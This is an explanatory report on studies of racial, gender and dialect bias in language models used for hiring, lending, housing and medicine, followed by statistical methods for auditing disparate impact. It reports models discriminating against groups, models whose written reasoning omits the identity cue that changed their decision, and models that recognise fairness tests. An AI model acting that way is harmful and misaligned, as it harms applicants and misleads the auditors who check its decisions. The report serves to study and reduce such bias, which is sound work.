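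However, the versions also differed in their adjectives. Women's résumés contained adjectives such as "empathetic" and men's contained ones such as "decisive", to imitate how people often write about each. Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of the adjectives from that of the name, title and pronouns. When the adjectives were identical, the male versions still received higher estimates from three of four models acting as a recruiter, but from only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it made up roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

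Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put 40 names signalling race and gender on 12 profiles for each of hiring, lending and emergency triage. The models gave a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The models shortlisted about 56% of the hiring profiles, and the rates for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. To check that their method could detect a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method reliably detected the larger ones, but not the smallest.

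*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest comparison across model generations. It tested whether 14 models would call back candidates for real entry-level job adverts, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, nine favoured black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, followed by GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model to favour men. Ten of the twelve later models with complete results on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude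 3 Haiku).

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and it included only one model from before 2024. Federal policy on "woke AI" is about such training adjustments.

Still, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a similar older pattern in a different kind of system. The three models it tested (E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) turn a text into a list of numbers, so that a program can pick out the résumés most similar to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put 120 first names on 554 résumés and compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of the tests and women's names in 11.1%. In some comparisons, black men's names came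 out behind in every test.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure the size of the gap in any test. The result also depended on how the researchers picked the names. In one set, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the make-up of the US population. Matching the names' frequencies differently could change which race came out ahead in most tests.

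The following year, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reported large gaps in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. When the prompt contained little more than a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and the description of its culture on its careers page. With Meta's details, the three commercial models chose black candidates for interview 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

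When gaps appeared, they favoured black and female candidates and reached about 12 points. Removing the diversity language from Meta's page, which seemed the likely cause, left gaps of similar size. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before deciding eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

### Dialect

Dialect, like a name, can signal race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models judge people who write in African American English with how they judge people who write in standard American English. Some texts were tweets paired with translations, so "I be so happy" in one version became "I am so happy" in the other. The prompts never mentioned race. The study tested twelve models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa,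 T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer products have since replaced.

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers, compared with 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. Texts in other dialects or with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes strongly enough to explain the result.

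The same experiments contain the clearest evidence of masking. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, and scored the adjectives each model used from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt only quoted African American English, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter out openly racist text and train against it, but that common feedback data contains no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and standard English equally. According to research reviewed in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English also makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, and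 the programs that score answers during feedback training tend to prefer standard English.

Newer models have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard English versions more favorably, usually by a small or moderate margin. Showing them both versions side by side widened the gaps, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects in these side-by-side ratings widened the gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that human feedback does not merely hide prejudice whenever race is obvious, because naming the dialect should then have narrowed the gaps. The study tested ratings of tweets rather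 than decisions to reject applicants, although an employer that screens social-media posts does something similar.

### Loans and housing

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on two versions of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. The first version kept the figures for the original neighbourhood, where black, Hispanic or Asian residents were numerous, and the second used figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's finances stayed the same. On average, the denial rate was higher for the first version by 12.0 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 with Llama-Open-Finance-8B, 4.1 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 with Mistral-7B.

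The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of the white versions. The approval rates were therefore 45.3% and 66.0%, an impact ratio of 0.69.

Mistral-7B's decisions were nearly equal across groups, but its reasons for denial differed. Among the New York applications it denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of the white versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "other". Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for denials more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information.

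These gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had no credit scores. The prompt also stated the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which is a much more explicit signal than an address. Vohra and Ravikiran, who used names and larger models, found no reliable gap in lending.

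In housing, the main concern is steering, or directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of race, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study from the National Fair Housing Alliance, asked seven models to recommend ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. The prompt described the buyer as black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race.

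In all four cities, some models pointed black and white buyers towards areas where their own group was more numerous. Adding a preference, such as a safe area for a family, usually increased the number of models that did so. For families in Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent black buyers to mostly black, often poorer ZIP codes on the South Side, and sent other buyers with the same preferences mainly to the North Side. In Houston, however, the steering of black buyers towards black areas reversed once the prompt included preferences. A developer who tested only one city could therefore miss the problem or get its direction wrong.

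### Medicine

In the newest medical audit, Young and Matthews gave pain cases to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The cases differed only in the patient's race and sex, which the text stated or signalled with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction. In 237 of 238 comparisons on cases written by clinicians, the average pain ratings for different patients were within a quarter point of each other on a ten-point scale.

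The evidence on strong painkillers is weaker because Young and Matthews's earlier, smaller study of four models could have missed a gap of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. The reference patient, a white man, received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

Other medical tests have found larger effects. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an earlier audit by the same pair, changing a patient's gender altered the triage decisions of five commercial models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. These rates include changes in either direction, some of which may be ordinary variation between runs. Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental-health assessments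 about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups with the same symptoms. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

### Why the results conflict

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement, but a developer's models can also favour different groups in different tasks. DeepSeek's models favoured women for callbacks in Gao and colleagues' test and men for salaries in Keita and colleagues' test, though the versions may have differed. Context also affects the results, as Meta's careers page showed. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in job adverts out of ten. When the adverts contained subtly exclusionary wording, the models gave the lowest scores, about 6.8, when playing black job seekers.

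Another possible cause is whether the model scores people one at a time or ranks them together. An earlier test with requests for charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority claimants when scoring but penalised some of them when ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their audit to look for this reversal and did not find it in hiring, lending or triage. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity test for hiring, but their data were too imprecise to do so for lending and triage. Side-by-side comparison does seem to enlarge dialect gaps, so the format may still matter.

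Being listed first also raised candidates by 0.11 places in the rankings, about twice the largest effect of race, but the data were not enough to show that order mattered more than race.

Models can often identify a bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented four applications that differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked in a separate session what the request had been for, the models described a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. This does not prove that the equal rankings masked a preference, because the models also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby. But this kind of audit reveals little about how a model ranks applicants with real differences. When Vohra and Ravikiran spread the names across applications of varying quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned a fairness test.

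Names are also an imperfect signal of race because they suggest education, income and citizenship. A model that answers differently for two names may be responding partly to class. If a study uses only a few names per group, the effect of one unusual name can be mistaken for an effect of race. Stating race directly avoids these problems, but it is the cue most likely to trigger the caution that developers train into models. Young and Matthews describe a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

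### What narrows the gaps

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In Karvonen and Marks's simple tests this worked almost perfectly, but the gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite four different such instructions. Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage results were also mixed. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, with no instruction, with an instruction to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, and with an instruction to act as a fair-lending examiner.

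| Model | No instruction | "Ignore the neighbourhood" | "Act as an examiner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general reminder to be fair and obey the credit law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap to 6.8 points. It also made the use of the vague reason "other" more unequal in three of the four models. All the prompts used a chat format that most of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. In a housing study, Samad and colleagues told the models to infer the buyer's priorities before recommending anything. This often reduced steering for black buyers but had no consistent effect for white buyers. In New York and Houston, it steered Hispanic buyers away from Hispanic areas.

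Even without names, résumés can contain proxies for race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Cities and word choices can also reveal identity, Wilson told GeekWire in *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*. Including a name can also change a score, whatever group the name suggests. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés with names lower than the same résumés without them, and others scored them higher, so an employer that deletes names would have to do so for every applicant.

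Further training can target a particular gap. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the same rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions shrank for about half of the twelve traits and grew for others, including intelligence. In side-by-side ratings, which the training had not used, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

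The most effective method so far edits the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, or vectors. Karvonen and Marks gave four open models invented cases about black and white people, averaged the vectors for each group, and took the difference. After rescaling, this gives a direction, *u*, along which the model's numbers vary with race. They found another for gender in the same way. When the model later reads a résumé and produces a vector *v*, the edit replaces it with

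*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the résumé's position along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If black-coded cases average 3 and white-coded cases average 1, every applicant's position is set to 2, and the rest of the vector stays the same.

This method reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points and most to less than 1, including those caused by the names of colleges. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a standard test of general knowledge. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model cannot use it, though the developer could. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for gaps between black and white candidates and between male and female candidates.

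### Do people correct biased recommendations?

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a real recruitment platform, offers some support for human review. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than automatic matching did, and fairer still when they deliberated more. But people choosing for themselves may behave differently from people checking a recommendation. In Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital study, doctors could override the health-care score but corrected little of its bias.

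A reviewer is unlikely to detect bias by reading the model's explanation. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them. A reviewer may also never see the applicants a biased model rejected. The retailer's recruiters, for example, read only the résumés above the cut-off.

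## How is disparate impact measured?

Disparate impact depends on how real applicants fared, so a paired test cannot measure it. An auditor needs a record of each applicant's group and the decision made on the application. Suppose a screener receives 600 applications from group A and 400 from group B, and selects 180 people from A and 80 from B. From these numbers, auditors usually calculate the size of the gap in selection rates and the probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large.

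### One audit, step by step

The first calculation comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. (The EEOC planned to rescind them with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2-1 vote to do so on 8 December 2026.) The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines give four steps:

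1. Divide the number selected in each group by the number who applied. The selection rates are 180/600 = 30% for A and 80/400 = 20% for B.
2. Find the group with the highest rate, which is A.
3. Divide each other group's rate by that one. B's impact ratio is 20/30 = 0.67.
4. Compare the result with four-fifths. Since 0.67 is below 0.8, the audit indicates adverse impact.

If there are several groups, the rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of black, 48% of Hispanic and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

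The second calculation starts by assuming that both groups had the same chance of selection. The screener selected 260 of 1,000 people, or 26%, so on that assumption about 104 of B's 400 applicants should have got through. Only 80 did. To find out whether luck could explain the shortfall, the auditor divides the gap in rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

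*z* = (*p*_A − *p*_B) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B)]

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the two selection rates, *p* is the overall rate, and *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of applicants. The standard error is √[0.26 × 0.74 × (1/600 + 1/400)] = 0.0283, so *z* = 0.10/0.0283 = 3.5. If the groups had equal chances, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about four of every 10,000 audits. That probability is the p-value. Statisticians usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, the threshold most federal courts use, which corresponds to a *z* above 1.96. Lawyers express *z* as a number of standard deviations, so they would describe B's shortfall as 3.5 standard deviations.

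The impact ratio can be imprecise even when the result is statistically significant. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.53 to 0.84. The audit is therefore strong evidence against equal chances, but the true ratio could still be slightly above four-fifths.

### Where the two tests disagree

Suppose an employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from group A and 2 of 10 from group B. The selection rates are again 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.67. But five places cannot be split evenly between two groups, so 3 to 2 is the smallest possible gap and is not evidence of disparate impact.

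In cases like this, the agencies suggest recalculating the rates as if one job had gone to the other group. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If one more black applicant and one fewer white applicant had been hired, the black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. When a single hire would reverse the result, the agencies do not infer adverse impact without other evidence, such as a low rate that persists for years.

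Large samples can produce the opposite conflict, in which a gap passes the four-fifths rule but is statistically significant. If a screener selects 50% of 10,000 applicants from group A and 48% of 10,000 from group B, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.96, well above the 0.8 threshold. But *z* is 2.8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 1 in 200 audits. At A's rate, about 200 more people in B would have been selected.

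The agencies knew about significance tests in 1978 but deliberately made them secondary, because even a large real difference often fails to reach significance when the numbers are small. If the main example had a tenth as many applicants, with 18 of 60 selected from one group and 8 of 40 from the other, each group's selection rate would be unchanged, but *z* would fall from 3.5 to 1.1. If significance were the main test, many employers would never have enough applicants to fail it.

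The four-fifths rule is only a starting point. Under the federal regulations (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. The agencies illustrate the first exception with a ban on hiring people with arrest records. If the ban disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationally, the pass rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

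### Practical significance in court

Statistical significance concerns whether a gap is real, and practical significance concerns whether it is big enough to matter. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers most of New England, illustrated the difference with a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. The excess over 50% is statistically significant, but it amounts to one flip in a thousand.

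The case concerned drug tests on police officers' hair. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on black officers and cadets in Boston were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets. The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test gave false positives with hair types common among black people. Both sides accepted the counts but described them differently. Black officers were nearly five times as likely to fail, while their pass rate, 98.7%, was 99% of the white rate.

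In 2012 the trial judge chose the second description because the EEOC's rule deals with "'selection' rates rather than 'exclusion' rates", as quoted by Califano and Kappelman (2012), lawyers who write for a workplace-litigation blog. The appeals court reversed this part of the ruling and held that plaintiffs do not have to prove practical significance to make their initial case. The gap over all eight years was more than seven standard deviations, and the gaps in three of the years were statistically significant on their own. Maatman and Riley (2014) report that the court found no numerical standard for practical significance, apart from the four-fifths rule, in any statute, regulation or earlier case. They add that the court thought that trivial gaps would seldom lead to lawsuits, because proving them takes a large sample, and that employers could still defend a test as job-related.

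Other courts have been less willing to count small gaps. In 1993 the Fifth Circuit called a difference of 4.5 percentage points trivial, while the Boston court accepted a difference of about one point. The same audit may therefore support a claim in one part of the country but not in another.

The argument about sample size is weaker for software than for police drug tests. If a platform screens a million people from each group and selects about half, a gap of 0.14 percentage points between the groups' selection rates would be statistically significant. At that scale nearly every system would fail a significance test, so somebody has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter. But the four-fifths rule is a poor way to judge that when most people pass. An employer could reject one in five members of group B and nobody from group A and still satisfy the rule, because the ratio of selection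 rates would be exactly 0.8.

### Measures for scores and errors

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that disparate impact in employment, lending and housing is typically measured as the difference in selection rates. In the main example, that difference is 10 percentage points, or 40 of B's 400 applicants. Computer scientists call this measure the statistical parity difference. In *FairRF*, d'Alosio and Moussa (2026) use its absolute value, which is convenient when software searches for the model with the smallest gap but does not show which group has the lower selection rate.

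The other measures need more data. The table gives the formula for each, where *m* is a group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary within the groups.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | *p*_B / *p*_A | How does B's chance of selection compare with A's? | Group and decision |
| Difference in selection rates | *p*_A − *p*_B | How many more people per hundred get through from A? | Group and decision |
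| Standardised mean difference | (*m*_A − *m*_B) / *s* | How far apart are typical scores before anyone sets a cut-off? | Group and score |
| Gap in false positive rates | FPR_A − FPR_B, where FPR = false positives / everyone without the outcome | Are people without the outcome misjudged more often in one group? | Group, prediction and true outcome |
| Gap in false negative rates | FNR_A − FNR_B, where FNR = false negatives / everyone with the outcome | Are people with the outcome missed more often in one group? | Group, prediction and true outcome |
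| Calibration | Among people with score *x*, the same share has the outcome in A and B, for every *x* | Does a score mean the same risk in every group? | Group, score and true outcome |

To see what the error rates add, suppose the employer had tried out all 1,000 applicants and found that 40% of each group were good at the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good at the job, selected | 150 | 64 |
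| Good at the job, rejected | 90 | 96 |
| Not good at the job, selected | 30 | 16 |
| Not good at the job, rejected | 330 | 224 |

The false negative rate, the share of good workers the screener rejects, is 90/240 = 37.5% for A and 96/160 = 60% for B. The false positive rates are much closer, at 30/360 = 8.3% for A and 16/240 = 6.7% for B. B's lower selection rate reflects more mistakes about good applicants rather than fewer good applicants, which an auditor could not have told from the selection rates alone.

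Two common standards are equal opportunity, which requires false negative rates to match across groups, and equalised odds, which requires false positive rates to match as well. Average odds is the mean of the gaps in false positive rates and true positive rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly identifies). Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out unless the analyst takes absolute values first. When base rates differ between groups, a model usually cannot satisfy all of these standards and calibration together.

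Which error harms an applicant depends on what the model predicts. If a hiring model predicts good performance, a false negative means a capable applicant loses a job, whereas if a lending model predicts default, it is a false positive that means a reliable borrower is refused a loan.

In practice, the employer would have performance reviews only for the 260 people it selected. From those, an auditor can calculate that 83% of A's hires and 80% of B's do well. The two figures are nearly equal, but they leave out the 96 good workers rejected from B. Calibration has the same limitation, because an auditor can check it only in the score ranges where outcomes are known. It also depends on which outcome is chosen. The health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was close to calibrated for future costs but badly miscalibrated for illness.

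### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose the screener's scores form a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 15 and averages of 60 for A and about 55 for B. The standardised mean difference is about 0.32. The employer can set the cut-off anywhere without changing any scores.

| Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Impact ratio | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
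| 80% | 70% | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 0.55 | 1.05 |

As the employer becomes more selective, the impact ratio gets worse while the ratio of rejection rates gets better. The first and third rows have the same 10-point difference in selection rates, but only the first passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor who reports a single ratio should therefore say which cut-off was used. If the employer ranks applicants and fills places from the top, the cut-off depends on the number of vacancies, so a screener that passed in a year of heavy hiring may fail when there are fewer vacancies.

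Under the guidelines, evidence that supports using a test as a minimum standard may still be too weak to justify ranking people by score.

### Who counts as an applicant, and at which stage?

The federal agencies define an applicant as anyone who has shown interest in a job in a way the employer's procedure allows. People who withdraw no longer count. In the main example, suppose 100 members of group B gave up during a long online questionnaire before the software scored them. Excluding them raises B's rate to 80/300 = 27% and the impact ratio to 0.89, and lowers *z* to 1.0. The employer then passes both tests, although its software and hires haven't changed.

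Excluding those 100 people would be right if they lacked a licence the job really requires, but misleading if the questionnaire itself drove them away. Under the guidelines, employers may have to justify standards that disproportionately discourage one group.

The choice of which stage to measure can matter as much. If recruiters interview the 260 people who got through and hire 18 from A and 12 from B, 3% of each group's original applicants get a job. Under the guidelines, the agencies test the whole process first and usually leave its parts alone if it shows no adverse impact. This "bottom line" approach limits what the agencies will investigate but does not protect an employer from private suits. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence when an earlier pass-fail test screened out more of one group. In this example, the recruiters'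 later choices do not help the 320 people from group B whom the software rejected.

The four-fifths rule also leaves out some protected groups. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but expressly exclude the laws on age and disability. An employer can calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 40, but the guidelines set no threshold for it.

### Combined traits and small groups

An employer can pass the four-fifths test for race and for sex separately and still treat a combination of the two much worse. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the screener selects 40 white men, 40 white women, 44 black men and 28 black women. The selection rate is 36% for black applicants and 40% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. It is 34% for women and 42% for men, a ratio of 0.81. But it is 28% for black women and 44% for black men, a ratio of only 0.64.

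The guidelines do not require a comparison of subgroups defined by both race and sex. In their answers, the agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. They added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup could suggest discrimination. The assumption is unsafe because a procedure can select each race and each sex at equal rates and still select a subgroup at a lower rate. New York City's law on hiring software does require impact ratios for combinations of sex and race.

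Dividing the data into more groups makes each group smaller and the results noisier. If two groups of 20 people each have the same 30% chance of selection, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 in about 62% of audits. An auditor who checks a dozen small groups will almost certainly find apparent violations that are due to chance. The guidelines limit this problem by requiring annual checks only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force or workforce, which leaves very small groups with little protection.

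Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds because they cause false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. The thesis proposes a test that adapts to group size, using a standard significance test for large groups and a Bayesian method, which expresses uncertainty as a range of plausible values, for small ones. Auditors would also report the smallest gap their data could have detected. For two groups of 20 with selection rates around 30%, that gap is roughly 28 percentage points under an ordinary significance test. A report of "no significant disparity" from such an audit means very little, and readers can't know that unless the auditor reports the detectable gap.

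The guidelines allow pooling several years of records when a single year's numbers are too small. But the significance test assumes that each result is independent. The Boston police department objected that its eight years of data included many of the same officers repeatedly. The court did not decide whether this was a serious flaw, because the department had barely developed the argument.

### Estimating race when nobody has recorded it

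Many organisations don't know their applicants' race. US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about it except for mortgages and a few other products, and job applicants can decline to answer. Employers still have a reason to keep records, because under the guidelines the agencies may infer adverse impact from missing data if a group is also under-represented in the job.

Auditors often fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health data and the CFPB later used in lending cases. It combines two facts about a person. Census tables give the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and census counts show where members of each race live. For each race *r*,

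P(*r* given surname and area) = P(*r* given surname) × P(area given *r*) / the sum of that product over all races

In the 2010 census, about 71% of people named Smith were white and 23% were black. Suppose an applicant is named Smith, and black Americans are five times as likely as white Americans to live in the applicant's area. Leaving other races aside, the weights are 0.23 × 5 = 1.15 for black and 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 for white, so the estimated chance that the applicant is black is 1.15/1.86, or 62%. If white Americans were instead five times as likely to live there, the estimate would be 6%.

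The auditor can then assign a person to a group only if the estimate is above some threshold, such as 80%. This drops the applicant named Smith from the audit. Alternatively, the auditor can count Smith as 0.62 of a black applicant and 0.38 of a white one, and calculate each group's selection rate from these fractions.

The method works better for Hispanic and Asian Americans, many of whom have distinctive surnames, than for black Americans, who share many surnames with white people. The estimate for black Americans relies heavily on address, so the method tends to misclassify black people in mostly white areas and white people in mostly black ones. Names acquired by marriage or adoption can also cause errors, and the method does poorly for people of more than one race. It doesn't estimate sex, which auditors usually infer from first names.

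Such errors can raise or lower a measured disparity. In the main example, suppose the auditor misclassifies 120 members of each group as members of the other. The group totals remain correct at 600 and 400. If the errors are unrelated to selection, the selection rates become 168/600 = 28% for A and 92/400 = 23% for B. The impact ratio is then 0.82 and *z* is 1.8, so a system that failed both tests now passes both.

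But address also tracks income and education, which affect selection. Suppose the 120 misclassified members of B live in richer areas and succeed at a rate of 30%, while the 120 misclassified members of A live in poorer areas and succeed at 20%. The measured rates are then 192/600 = 32% and 68/400 = 17%, and the ratio falls to 0.53, below the true 0.67. In a particular case, surname-and-address estimates may therefore exaggerate disparities, as some lenders complain, or hide them, as some advocates suspect. To find out which, an auditor needs self-reported race for a sample of the same applicants.

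### What a passing audit does not prove

Equal selection rates do not show that a screener measures anything relevant to the job. A lottery would pass a test of selection rates but would be useless for choosing employees. Equal rates also do not establish that an employer has complied with the law. The EEOC describes the four-fifths rule as a basis for an initial inference, and unlawful discrimination may exist whatever the size of the gap in selection rates. A manager who rejects one applicant because of her race has broken the law even if the company's impact ratio is 1.0.

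Error rates and calibration are reliable only if the labels are, even though they look like more demanding measures. When the labels come from biased hiring records, a biased screener can look accurate.

A failed audit is not conclusive either, because the gap may come from a legitimate requirement that one group meets less often. Ferrara describes a test for this that needs only the applicants' characteristics and the final ranking. The auditor uses statistical models to remove the parts of the ranking and of group membership that job-related features explain, then checks whether the remainders are still related. If they are, applicants with similar qualifications are being ranked differently depending on their group. The auditor still has to decide which features are job-related, which is often the main dispute in court.

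Pooling records from several employers can hide a disparity at each of them. Suppose a vendor sells the same screener to two companies. One selects 10% of 600 applicants from group A and 7% of 400 from group B. The other selects 50% of 400 from group A and 35% of 600 from group B. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.70, but the combined figures are 260 of 1,000 for group A and 238 of 1,000 for group B, a ratio of 0.92. The combined ratio is higher because a larger share of group B applied to the company with the higher selection rates. An employer that relies on a vendor's certificate based on pooled data could be well below four-fifths for its own applicants.

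## Can one system satisfy every definition of fairness?

One system generally cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. If two groups have different base rates and the system makes mistakes, it cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also be equally predictive for both. Researchers proved this in response to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending.

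### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Its article *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica treated anything above 4 as a prediction of rearrest.

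| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher score (the false positive rates). Among people with a new arrest, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score (the false negative rates). COMPAS therefore more often overestimated risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants.

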